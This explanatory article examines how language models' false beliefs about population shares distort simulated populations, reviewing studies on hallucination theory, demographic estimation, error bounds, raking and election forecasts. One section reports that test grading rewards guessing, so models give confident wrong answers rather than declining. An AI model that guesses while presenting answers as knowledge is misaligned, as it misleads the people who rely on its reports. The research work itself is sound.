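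OpenAI's o4-mini gave a more accurate estimate than five real records did 74% of the time on health, but only 37% of the time on jobs. Against 30 records, those rates fell to 38% and 9%. On finance, the rate was about half in both comparisons. Renda and colleagues found that a model's confidence was a useful guide to its accuracy on health, but not reliably on jobs or finance. Combining o4-mini's estimate with a few real records usually gave a better answer than the records alone.

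### Does web search help?

Chen and colleagues proposed connecting HAG's world knowledge model to a search system, but the available tests suggest that search access may not be enough. Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 access to the web for 11 tasks on which it had scored zero, and it scored zero on all of them again.

In a preliminary experiment with 25 questions per source, Hobor and colleagues found that search made answers worse overall. The median error rose by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The error fell by about half for GPT-5.2, but with only 32 matched questions, the drop could be due to chance. They conclude that search disrupts models that already know a subject well and helps those that don't. The result for Gemini 3 Pro fits this conclusion, since it was the most accurate of the four models they compared. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't, because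 it had larger errors than GPT-5.2 in the main test.

Both sets of questions were hard to answer with a search engine, because few if any web pages state the answers. Hobor and colleagues chose their statistics for that reason. Neither experiment tested whether search is more useful when a model doesn't know what a topic is, but it may be, since a single page can explain that a feed is for Black users and not about satellites.

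### Knowing how a group answers

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested a related ability, predicting the behaviour of a group whose make-up is given. It told models which group of people had answered a question and asked for the percentage who chose each option. The questions came from 20 datasets covering people in more than 130 countries, and ranged from opinion polls to moral dilemmas. A world knowledge model, by contrast, must supply the make-up of the group.

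Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored highest of the 45 models, with 40.8 out of 100. Giving every option the same share would score zero, and ten models scored below that. Larger models did better and extra reasoning made little difference, as in Hobor and colleagues' test. All five leading models that Hu and colleagues examined did worse when asked about a specific group instead of the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious people were and smallest for groups defined by gender, although Hu and colleagues had deliberately picked questions on which groups disagree.

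*SimBench* scores correlated strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of graduate-level knowledge in 14 subjects (r = 0.939). If that relationship is real, general progress in AI should also improve models' knowledge of populations. But Hu and colleagues calculated the correlation from only eight models, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.99.

Exam scores can also overstate what a model can produce unaided. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has models write encyclopedia articles from memory, reports that evidence confirmed 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims on subjects that Wikipedia covers. That is more than 21 points below the model's score on MMLU, the exam that MMLU-Pro extends. A model writing a demographic tree has to produce the answers itself, which is harder than recognizing the right one among several choices.

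### Why errors gather on rare, recent and ambiguous topics

Language models get some facts wrong partly because those facts follow no rule. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to new numbers, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often a model will get such facts wrong after its initial training to predict text.

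The proof uses an old statistical estimate. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species recorded only once, then about 5% of future sightings will be of new species. The same estimate applies to facts in a training text. If half of the facts of some type appear exactly once, about half of the facts of that type in new text will be missing from the training text. A calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match real frequencies, must produce unfamiliar statements about that often. The model has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all plausible statements of this type are false. The rate of false statements is therefore at least about the share of facts that appear once, minus a correction for any miscalibration and some terms that are usually small.

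*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after initial training. It will rarely get a capital city wrong, because every capital appears many times. In simulations reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once, which agrees with the theory.

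Limited memory may add to the problem. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) shows that a model without room to store every fact tends to accept many false statements as true, even if its training data included all the true ones. This also happens when the facts are random and make up a small minority of the plausible statements, so both theories predict errors about obscure details.

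What a small online community is and who runs it are facts of this kind. The proportions of different kinds of people in it are less arbitrary, since a model can infer from similar communities that, for example, many academics have doctorates. The theories therefore apply more directly to mistakes about what the community is than to mistakes about these proportions, though the first kind will cause the second.

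An experiment by Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, suggests that a model does not fall back on general averages when it knows nothing about a topic. They trained very small models on biographies of invented people, each with details such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The models first learned the overall proportions, such as how common each university was. Their progress then stalled for a while before they learned which university each person attended.

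Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on people who were not in the training text. Early in training, the models roughly predicted the overall proportions, which is the ideal answer for an unfamiliar person. Once they began to learn about individuals, they made confident and wrong predictions about unfamiliar people too, although with less confidence than for people in the training text. If the same is true of topics, a model that has learned many online communities well will give an unfamiliar one a specific but false profile. This is a large extrapolation from tiny models and single facts, but it would explain how a simulated population can be badly wrong and still look well researched.

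Gaps in a trained model's knowledge are hard to fill with further training. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their models further on new people, the models quickly lost much of their knowledge about the original people and learned about the new ones slowly. Plečko and colleagues found that further training on samples from the survey data brought little benefit.

Text about recent topics is also scarce. Kalai and Vempala note that even a well-publicized article appears only once or so until others begin to mention it. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training text, but PELCRA's *LLMLagBench*, which tests models on dated events to see where accuracy drops, found that real cutoffs often differ from the published ones by months or years. Many models have several partial cutoffs, so their knowledge declines in stages. A researcher can't assume that a model knows a community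 well just because the community existed before the published cutoff.

Language models can also misinterpret ambiguous names. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered a term from statistics, Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek a type of group purchase. All three were wrong, and none asked for context. A model could likewise assume a meaning for a short topic name such as "GreenSky". According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), false statements can also become more likely than true ones when the training text expresses the true fact inconsistently, as it might for a community that goes by several names.

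This suggests that errors will be larger for countries that appear less often in the training text, but the tests described here can't settle that. Plečko and colleagues used only American data, as did Renda and colleagues for health. The models that Hobor and colleagues tested beat the 50% guess more often on international health statistics (69.6%) than on the American health survey (60.9%), but the questions were different, so this is not evidence that models know other countries better.

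### Why models answer anyway

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most popular tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but can't lower it. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of its answers wrong and still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

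Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced their accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would leave it out. In another run, the researchers told the models that declining would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Without the safeguard, all four models would have scored higher by never answering.

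Models have improved since then. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. The best accuracy rose from 56% around March 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro) to 79% by early December (Claude Fable 5.2), even though the later score is on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Knowing more has not made every model more willing to decline questions. Claude Fable 5.2 failed to get 21% of questions right. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it gave wrong answers to about 12% of questions, more than half of those it missed. The corresponding figure for two of Google's Gemini 4 models was only 4%, which shows that a developer can train a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer.

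Artificial Analysis asks for single facts, however, and allows the model to decline, whereas HAG's prompt leaves no room for that.

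## How does one false belief skew a whole population without any simulated person looking wrong?

HAG's software multiplies whatever shares the world knowledge model supplies, whether they are guesses or known facts. One wrong number near the top of a demographic tree can therefore change the make-up of the whole population.

### One wrong share, followed through

In an invented example, an online community is debating a proposal. In reality 30% of its members have a degree, but the model believes that 70% do. The model's other beliefs are right: 60% of graduates and 20% of other members have high incomes, and 70% of high earners and 40% of everyone else support the proposal. The example also assumes that each simulated person answers as a real member with the same attributes would. This is generous, since Özkan found that independent agents tend to give the model's default answer too often.

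The share of members with high incomes is

- in reality: 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 32%
- in the simulation: 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 48%

and support for the proposal is

- in reality: 0.32 × 0.70 + 0.68 × 0.40 = 49.6%
- in the simulation: 0.48 × 0.70 + 0.52 × 0.40 = 54.4%

The proposal would narrowly fail in the real community, but it passes in the simulated one. The model's only false belief is about how many members have degrees, not about the proposal or how income depends on education.

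| | Real members, per 100 | Simulated members, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, high income | 18 | 42 |
| Degree, lower income | 12 | 28 |
| No degree, high income | 14 | 6 |
| No degree, lower income | 56 | 24 |

Both kinds of graduate are 2.3 times as common as they should be, and both kinds of non-graduate are less than half as common as they should be. But all four kinds of people exist in the real community, and the split between high and lower incomes is correct among both graduates and non-graduates.

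The error shrinks at each step from education to income to support. Graduates are 40 points more likely than others to have high incomes, so a 40-point error in education becomes a 16-point error in income (0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16). High earners are 30 points more likely than others to support the proposal, so the error in support is 4.8 points (0.16 × 0.30 = 0.048).

*A numbers-on-foreheads game* (2015) includes a proof of the general rule that passing two distributions through the same later step can't increase the total variation distance between them. So if all the later beliefs are right, the error in the simulated people's answers is at most the error at the top of the tree. How much smaller it is depends on the question. All 40 points would reach the result if every graduate supported the proposal and nobody else did, and none would if graduates and others had the same views. The rule limits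 the error in the shares of people giving each answer but not the effects of that error, and in a close vote 4.8 points are enough to reverse the outcome.

### How errors at different levels add up

A real tree will usually have errors at several levels. There is an upper limit on their combined effect:

TVD of the whole population ≤ E₁ + E₂ + … + E₅

E₁ is the TVD between the model's shares and the real ones at the top level. E₂ is the average of the same distance within each top-level group, weighted by the group's real size, and the later terms are averaged the same way at each level below. *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples* (Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty, 2017) proves a slightly looser version, in which the later terms lack the factor of ½ and so count double. *Testing Graph Clusterability* (2018) gives the version above for two levels, and applying it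 repeatedly extends it to five.

The bound holds because we can correct the model's tree one level at a time, starting at the top. Correcting the top level leaves everything below as it was, so it changes the population by exactly E₁. Correcting the second level then changes it by exactly E₂, and so on until the tree is right. The distance between the original tree and the corrected one can't be more than the sum of these changes.

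In the example, E₁ is 0.40 and the other terms are zero, so the limit is 0.40. The four rows of the table differ by 24, 16, 8 and 32 people per 100. Half their sum is 40 per 100, or 0.40, so the error equals the limit.

Suppose the model also believes that only 50% of graduates have high incomes, when the truth is 60%. This adds 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 to the limit, but the actual TVD stays at 0.40, because the second mistake only moves people from high-income graduates to other graduates, and both groups are still too common. The share of high earners falls from 48% to 41%, which is closer to the true 32%. If the model believed that about 37% of graduates had high incomes, the share of high earners would be almost exactly right. A researcher who checked income alone would then miss that the population has more than twice as many graduates as it should.

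The limit also shows that errors near the top matter most, because an error in the top shares affects everybody, while one further down affects only the people on that branch. In a full HAG tree, with 625 forks at the bottom level, a completely false answer at one average-sized bottom fork misplaces at most 0.16% of the population. Small errors throughout the tree can do more damage, since shares that are off by five points at each of five levels can put the whole population off by as much as 25 points.

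HAG puts the attribute with the most influence on opinion at the top, so an error there is likely to affect the result. The shares for that attribute are probably also the hardest to estimate, because the model has only the topic to go on, while further down it can draw on general knowledge, such as how income varies with education. HAG queries the model for the top shares once.

### Five kinds of error

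The most damaging mistake a tree can contain is to confuse its topic with another. A model that takes the beekeepers' hashtag for a football club's will describe football supporters at every level of the tree, so none of the terms in the limit is likely to be small. The tree can still be entirely accurate about football supporters, and its personas will fit together well because they describe a real crowd.

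A model can also choose the wrong attributes even when it understands the topic. The mix of men and women in the AcademicSky population, for example, depends largely on which survey respondents happen to fit the rest of each description. Chen and colleagues blame this kind of error for the poor results of their fixed list of attributes, which they say used levels for irrelevant attributes and left out important ones.

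Pollsters made a similar mistake before the American presidential election of 2016. Graduates were more likely than other people to answer surveys, and in key states they were more likely to support Hillary Clinton. Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023) concluded in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* that many polls, especially at state level, overstated her support because they did not adjust for education. Another cause of the error was that about 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the last week, and they favoured Donald Trump by wide margins.

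Even with the right topic and attributes, the model may give wrong shares, as it does for graduates in the example. The low estimates that Hobor and colleagues found for common health conditions would cause this error in a simulation about health.

Omitted categories are a different problem, because they can arise even when the model's estimate of every share is correct. HAG limits the model to five values at each fork, with a focus on the most significant ones. Suppose a community's members come from a dozen countries, and the five largest groups make up 80% of it. A model that lists only those five has to spread the remaining 20% among them, so a country with 40% of the members gets 50%.

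These omissions compound. If each level of a five-level tree leaves out 10% of the people who reach it, the tree covers only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the real population, and the other 41% have no counterpart in the simulation.

Rounding removes more personas. HAG rounds each persona's quota to a whole number, with small adjustments to keep the total right. In a population of 1,000, a persona with a 0.04% share has a quota of 0.4, which rounds to zero. A full tree has 3,125 personas, so at least two-thirds of them must go unfilled with only 1,000 people.

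The last kind of error is wrong dependence between attributes. Suppose the model correctly estimates that 30% of members have degrees and 32% have high incomes, but the software combines the two as if they were unrelated, as HAG-Flat does. Highly paid graduates then make up 0.30 × 0.32 = 9.6% of the population instead of 18%. Support for the proposal still comes out at 49.6%, because it depends only on income. But a company planning a product for highly paid graduates would underestimate its market by almost half.

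Wrong relationships between traits can also change how the simulated people behave. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' bias grew when personas combined traits that rarely go together in survey data. Checking individuals might reveal the odd combinations, but a highly paid person without a degree would not stand out.

### Real people in the wrong quotas

Filling the places with World Values Survey respondents does not correct the shares. In a population of 1,000, the false belief in the example creates 700 places for graduates and 300 for everyone else. If the survey contains 700 suitable graduates, the software selects them and records that it filled every place with a real person. With correct beliefs, it would have selected 300 graduates and 700 others and recorded the same thing. The proportion of places filled shows whether the survey has enough people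 of each kind, but not how many people of each kind take part in the topic.

Using real respondents improves the details that the tree doesn't specify. A graduate from the survey comes with the religion and marital status of an actual graduate, rather than details that a model invented. But the survey covered a country's general population, and graduates in the community may be different.

Pollsters have the same difficulty with their own respondents. *Trump +1 in Florida* (Gelman, 2016) describes an exercise in which the *New York Times* gave four teams the raw data from a poll of 867 people in Florida. Together with the newspaper's own pollster, they produced five estimates, ranging from a four-point lead for Clinton to a one-point lead for Trump. All five used the same answers but differed mainly in how they decided who was likely to vote and which electorate the sample should match. Only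 Gelman's team put Trump ahead, largely because it adjusted for party registration and the sample contained more registered Democrats than the team expected among voters. Gelman adds that the disagreement was smaller than it looks, with a standard deviation of about one point in each candidate's share, though it was enough to change who was in the lead.

Kennedy and colleagues explain that elections are harder to poll than other subjects because nobody yet knows who will vote. For most polls, pollsters can adjust the sample to very accurate figures for the national population, but for an election they need "educated estimates about the profile of the voting electorate". A world knowledge model supplies a similar estimate for the people involved in a topic. Pollsters can at least start from the records of earlier elections, but most topics have no comparable records.

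### Why checking people one at a time fails

A reviewer who reads the simulated community's personas will find graduates with high incomes, graduates with lower incomes, and other kinds of people who exist in the real community. No persona is impossible or contradicts itself. The simulated community has too many of some kinds of people and too few of others, which can't be seen in any single persona.

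Averaging the reviewer's marks doesn't help much either. Suppose a reviewer gives 5 out of 5 to highly paid graduates and lower-paid non-graduates, who fit expectations, and 4 to the other two kinds. The real community would average 4.74 and the simulated one 4.66. If the false belief had made the most typical kinds of people more common, the skewed population would have scored higher than the real one. GPT-4o's individual consistency scores for HAG could have this problem.

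*Deus Ex Machina and Personas from Large Language Models* (Salminen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how different a set of personas can look when judged individually and as a population. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote 450 personas of people addicted to alcohol, opioids, gambling, online shopping or social media. Four user experience researchers divided the full set among themselves to evaluate, and five public health professionals rated a sample of 30 without knowing that a computer had written them. Both groups found the personas believable and consistent.

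The totals showed two strange patterns that no single persona could have revealed. Judging by their names, 85.6% of the personas were American, although the prompts had not mentioned a country. When the prompt left gender open, exactly half the personas were men.

Whether these patterns are errors depends on whom the personas were meant to represent, which the prompts did not specify. Similarly, Salminen and colleagues found that GPT-4 associated social media addiction with the youngest adults and alcohol addiction with people aged 55 to 64, but without baseline data they could not say whether these associations were accurate.

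According to Hu and colleagues, most research on simulated people has focused on making individuals realistic, and most methods do nothing to make the population as a whole match its target. A researcher who follows common practice may therefore check the personas thoroughly but never check whether they appear in the right proportions.

### Why more simulated people don't help

A larger simulation reduces sampling noise, the chance variation from drawing a limited number of people, but it doesn't reduce bias, the gap between the true figure and the one the simulation would give with an unlimited number of people. In the example, the bias in support is 4.8 points at any size. The table assumes the simulated result comes out exactly as expected, at 54.4%.

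| Simulated people | 95% interval for support | Part of the expected squared error due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44.6% to 64.2% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 51.3% to 57.5% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 53.4% to 55.4% | 99% |

With 100 people, the interval includes the true figure of 49.6%, and a careful researcher would call the vote too close to predict. With 1,000, the interval lies entirely above 50%, so the same researcher would confidently but wrongly predict a majority.

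Survey researchers know this problem well. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post, quotes one of the researchers on the study it covers, who confirms that biases persist as a sample grows and make up more of the total error. In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, Meng warns that more data makes us surer of wrong conclusions. Meng calculated that if 2.3 million eligible voters had reported whether they supported Trump, a very slight link between people's preferences and whether they reported them would have made the result only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

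Two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India provide a real example. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares them with official records from 2021. The larger survey typically had 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%, while the smaller one had 2,700 and an average error of 14%.

The same reasoning lets us express a simulation's accuracy as the size of the random sample of real members that would typically be as accurate. In the example, even with unlimited simulated people, the estimate of support is only as accurate as a sample of about 108 real members. The equivalent is eight or nine members for the share of high earners, and one or two for the share of graduates. Asking ten members of the community whether they had a degree would usually have given a better figure than the model did.

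Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, gave 16 language models a description of a population and a survey question, and asked for the share of people choosing each answer. Averaged over 961 questions from older surveys, the best model was as accurate as a sample of 23 random respondents. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, the best model was as accurate as a sample of 49. Having a model answer as 16 separate people was not consistently better than asking it for the shares directly. Simulating individuals may be useful for other reasons, but it does not seem to add to a model's knowledge of the population.

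Adding simulated people creates false confidence, so one remedy is to limit how many are used to calculate the confidence interval. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give an example in which the true share is 40% and the simulated share is 60%. The interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, and from about 18 answers it is narrow enough to miss the true share. They set the limit by testing different numbers of simulated answers on similar questions that real people have answered, and choosing the largest number at which the intervals still nearly always contain the real result. The resulting interval is still centred on the wrong figure, but it is wide enough to allow for the model's typical bias.

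### How many people it takes to notice

Counting does reveal a false share if the researcher knows the true one. Suppose that a reliable survey has found that 32% of the community have high incomes. For a gap of size d from a known share p to stand out from sampling noise at the usual 95% level, the researcher needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

simulated people. The gap in the example is 16 points, so n = 3.84 × 0.32 × 0.68 / 0.16² ≈ 33. A gap of two points would take about 2,100. At these sizes the chance of noticing is only about even, because the gap in the sample is as likely to be smaller than the true gap as larger. For a four-in-five chance, the researcher needs about 70 people for the 16-point gap and about 4,300 for the two-point gap.

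Chen and colleagues use the same formula, adjusted for small populations, to decide how many personas their human reviewers should check. For a population of 1,000, the formula gives a sample of 88. That would be enough to expose a 16-point gap if the reviewers counted the high earners and knew the true share, but they assessed the personas one by one instead.

A researcher who has the demographic tree can read the model's figure of 70% graduates from the first branch without taking a sample. The real figure of 30% has to come from another source, because neither the tree nor a count of a million simulated people contains it.

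## How far do the errors carry into a simulation's results?

A simulation with the wrong mix of people can still give the right answer. Chen and colleagues write that failing to match the real population "inevitably leads to significant divergence in simulation trajectories", but they ran no simulations, and "inevitably" is too strong. How much the wrong mix distorts the results depends on what the researcher asks and on whether the simulated people answer separately or influence one another.

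### When people answer separately

Suppose the simulated people fill in a poll without talking to each other. For each group, let p be its real share of the population, q its share in the simulation, and r the percentage of its members who answer yes. The real result is the sum of p × r over all groups, and the simulated result is the sum of q × r. The difference between them is

bias = Σ (q − p) × r

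In the soda example, the simulated share of young shoppers was 25 percentage points too high and the share of old shoppers was 25 points too low. Since 80% of young shoppers and 20% of old shoppers would still buy, the simulation overestimates the share of all shoppers who would still buy by 0.25 × 80 − 0.25 × 20 = 15 points.

The errors in the shares always add up to zero, because each extra person in one group means a missing person in another. Subtracting the same number from every group's response therefore leaves the bias unchanged. If that number is the midpoint between the highest and lowest responses, what remains of each response is at most half the range between them. The absolute errors in the shares add up to twice the TVD, so

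size of the bias ≤ TVD × (highest response − lowest response)

For the shoppers, this limit is 0.25 × 60 = 15 points, which equals the bias. The two are always equal when there are only two groups. For the online community with too many graduates, the limit is 0.40 × 30 = 12 points, but the bias was 4.8 points because only part of the error in education carried over to income.

The limit is useful even when the researcher can only guess the TVD. If no two groups differ by more than 20 points on a question, a population with a TVD of 0.30 can shift the result by at most six points.

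Errors cancel when the people the simulation has too many of would, on average, give the same answers as the people it has too few of. In this invented example, the model puts too many people in the middle age group:

| | Real share | Simulated share | Yes to question A | Yes to question B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 30% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Middle | 40% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Oldest | 30% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
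| Real result | | | 50% | 36% |
| Simulated result | | | 50% | 44% |

The simulation is exactly right on question A and eight points off on question B, the largest error its TVD of 0.20 allows. A researcher who validated the population only on question A would miss the error on question B.

Comparisons between two scenarios are often more reliable than single results, because wrong group sizes bias the difference only if the groups react differently to the change. If a price rise puts off ten in every hundred shoppers in each age group, a simulation with the wrong mix of ages will still get the drop in sales right.

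All this assumes that each simulated group answers as its real counterpart would. If the simulated response is s instead of r, the total error has a second part:

total error = Σ (q − p) × r + Σ q × (s − r)

The two parts of the error can have opposite signs, so correcting the population can make a result less accurate by removing an error that was offsetting the other.

For the same reasons, a simulated population that is closer to the truth is not always more useful. *LLM-SAA* (2026) compares distributions generated by language models in three kinds of decision problem and concludes that standard distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, can mislead about which distributions lead to good decisions.

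Matching personas to the population seems to help in general. When Hu and colleagues tested their aligned personas on seven tasks, the personas behaved more realistically than widely used sets did. But Hu and colleagues had also selected their personas for quality, so the closer match to the population may not account for all the improvement.

### Health records for Colorado and Mississippi

*Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to a language model's errors when its output is used to build a larger population. It tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the latter of which produced the Bluesky anomaly.

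Each model generated records of adults in Colorado and Mississippi, with answers to 14 questions from a large American health survey. The questions covered demographics, health insurance, illnesses and habits such as smoking. The models received no real records or target percentages, only an instruction to use what they knew about the survey and other sources to make the proportions and combinations of answers realistic. They wrote 75 records at a time until there were 6,220 for Colorado and 3,044 for Mississippi, as many as in the real survey.

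Anderson and colleagues then reweighted the records for each census tract, a small area roughly the size of a neighbourhood, until the totals for age, sex, race, income and education each matched official totals. This method is called raking. Copying the records in proportion to their weights produced 4.4 million simulated adults for Colorado and 2.2 million for Mississippi. Each adult kept the insurance, illnesses and habits of the record it came from. For comparison, they built a population for each state from the real survey in the same way.

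Before raking, the records resembled the real survey on most questions. Both models correctly made Colorado healthier than Mississippi, but slightly exaggerated the difference. JSD averaged 0.031 bits across all questions and was almost zero for sex, but insurance was by far the worst, at 0.129. Gemini gave too many people insurance through an employer. GPT, especially in Mississippi, put too many on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. Both models produced far too few uninsured people, and GPT produced none.

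Raking could not fix this because it only reweights existing records, and no weighting can create uninsured people when every record has insurance. Among the four populations built from the models' records, raking reduced the mean JSD for insurance only from 0.129 to 0.104. The overall mean after raking was lower, at 0.070, because it includes the two populations built from the real survey.

Other errors shrank a great deal, and some grew. These are the JSDs for GPT's Mississippi records, which were the least accurate of the four sets to begin with:

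| | Before raking | After raking |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.178 | 0.121 |
| Income | 0.102 | 0.032 |
| Smoking | 0.093 | 0.023 |
| Heart disease | 0.060 | 0.011 |
| Body mass index | 0.008 | 0.048 |

Across both models, both states and all 14 questions, 35 of the 56 errors shrank after raking, 14 grew and 7 stayed the same. Raking can reduce an error in smoking without using any data on smoking, because smoking varies with income and education. The result for body mass index might reflect two errors that had cancelled each other. If GPT had the wrong mix of incomes and the wrong link between income and weight, the overall figures could look right until raking corrected the incomes.

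Anderson and colleagues also checked whether the populations varied correctly from place to place. They calculated the shares of people in each tract who were insured and who were in fair or poor health, then correlated these shares with outside estimates. A correlation of 1 means the tracts follow the same pattern as the estimates, and 0 means there is no relationship.

| | Real survey | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-4.1 |
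|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, Colorado | 0.592 | 0.216 | −0.084 |
| Insurance, Mississippi | 0.476 | 0.264 | 0.025 |
| Fair or poor health, Colorado | 0.830 | 0.744 | 0.773 |
| Fair or poor health, Mississippi | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.857 |

The models' insurance maps were nearly useless, while their health maps were about as good as those from the real survey. (If everybody in GPT's populations were insured, every tract would have the same rate and there would be no correlation to calculate. Some other answer must have counted as uninsured, but Anderson and colleagues do not explain this.)

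Simulated health still correlated well with the outside estimates, probably because health depends heavily on age, income and education, for which raking supplied the correct totals in every tract. Given those totals, a model needs little more than the pattern that older and poorer people tend to be less healthy. The outside estimates also come from a statistical model based on the same survey, which may make them easier to match than a direct count. Correlation doesn't measure whether the overall level is right. In Colorado, both models' populations had too few people in poor health, so they would be better for choosing where to put a clinic than for deciding how many patients it should expect.

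These results are only partly about false beliefs. The models wrote individual records and did not state population shares, and GPT-4.1 presumably encodes the fact that some Americans have no insurance. It may have left them out because it kept generating typical people. Either way, a simulated policy for the uninsured would have nobody to help in GPT-4.1's Colorado population, however realistically the agents behaved. Anderson and colleagues studied only the population and left the effect on simulations to future work.

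### A forecast in which Democrats win every state

In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li and colleagues examined a simulation's outcome. They forecast American presidential elections with 1,000 personas per state, whose age, sex and race they sampled from census data. They used six openly available language models and generated about a million personas in total, varying how much of each persona a model wrote. When the models wrote the most, the Democrats won every state in the forecast, although one model, Yi-34B, leaned to the right. In the actual 2024 election, the Republican candidate won 31 of the 50 states.

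The shares of each age, sex, race and state came from the census, so false beliefs about them can't explain this error. It must have arisen within the groups, either from the details the models added or from how the simulated people then voted. If a model gave too many Texans progressive opinions, for example, the population would be wrong on an attribute the census does not cover.

Even then, the model would not necessarily estimate that most Texans are progressive. Li and colleagues point to the positive, subjective language of the generated personas, which suggests that the error comes from how the model writes rather than from a mistaken estimate. Özkan's election test also suggests that a model can have accurate knowledge of a result and still fail to reproduce it when simulating individual voters. Li and colleagues did not ask their models what share of each state holds which views,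 so their experiment doesn't establish whether the models had false knowledge. It does show that correct census shares are not enough to make a forecast correct.

Li and colleagues conclude that the field needs a systematic science of persona generation. Their results support this but are weak evidence about hallucination in particular.

### When people influence one another

The limit on bias no longer applies once simulated people react to each other, because each group's response then depends on who else is in the population. An example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how much this can matter. In a crowd of 100, one person will start a riot alone, another will join after one person has rioted, a third after two have, and so on up to someone who needs 99 others to go first. Everyone ends up rioting. If the person who needs one other to go first needs two instead, only the first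 person riots.

The two crowds differ in one person out of 100, so their TVD is 0.01. If each person answered separately, this difference could change the result by at most one percentage point, but here it changes the number of rioters from 100 to 1.

This is consistent with the rule that later steps can't increase the TVD. When simulated people interact, the rule applies to whole crowds instead of single people, and small differences between the two populations add up over a crowd. If software independently draws 100 people from each of two populations with a TVD of 0.01, the TVD between the two distributions of crowds can be as high as 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

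Interaction can also erase an error. If everyone joins once 10% of the crowd has, the result is the same whether 40% or 60% would have joined without encouragement. An error in these shares matters most when it moves a group across a tipping point.

Nobody knows in general where the tipping points are. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reviews research on how large a committed minority must be to overturn a social convention. Estimates from theoretical models range from 10% to 40% of the population, and controlled experiments with people support about 25%. But some real changes in language and society seem to have needed as little as 0.3%. If the threshold is 25%, a language model that estimates a committed group at 30% when the true figure is 20% will produce a change that would not happen in reality. If the threshold is 10%, the same mistake may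 affect only the speed of the change.

The tipping threshold can depend on the population. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments by Andreoni and others in which measurable features of a population predicted its tipping point, and later work in which the threshold depended on how people met in groups. A false belief about a population could therefore change both the size of a minority and the size it needs to reach to tip the population.

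The make-up of the population also has large effects in experiments with language model agents. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) studies networks of generalist and specialist models and finds that this make-up was the main driver of changes in consensus. The shape of the network made the effects larger or smaller but never reversed them.

*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) varied the personalities in simulated societies of 100 agents. The agents discussed contested political topics on a social network, where they could post, reply and choose whom to follow. In the runs with six topics, the mix of personalities explained 53.2% of the variation in how widely opinions were spread, and the topic explained 12.3%. These percentages depend on how much the tested mixes differed, and Bin Tareaf deliberately made some mixes very different.

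A more relevant comparison for simulation builders is between the study's baseline mix and one based on published personality norms for real people. In the original runs with two topics, switching to the realistic mix reduced the variance of opinions by 0.79, from about 1.26. A researcher who assumed the baseline mix would have found much more disagreement than one who used the realistic mix.

The direction of such effects is hard to guess. In Bin Tareaf's simulations, agreeable people made a society converge on more extreme opinions, although one might expect them to make it more moderate. Only 25 of their 598 replies went to someone on the other side of the issue, compared with 72 of 435 in the baseline society. Raising openness to experience increased polarization when agreeableness was low and reduced it when agreeableness was high. In an interacting simulation, the effect of one wrong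 share may depend on all the others, so a researcher may not be able to add up the effects group by group, as they can with separate answers.

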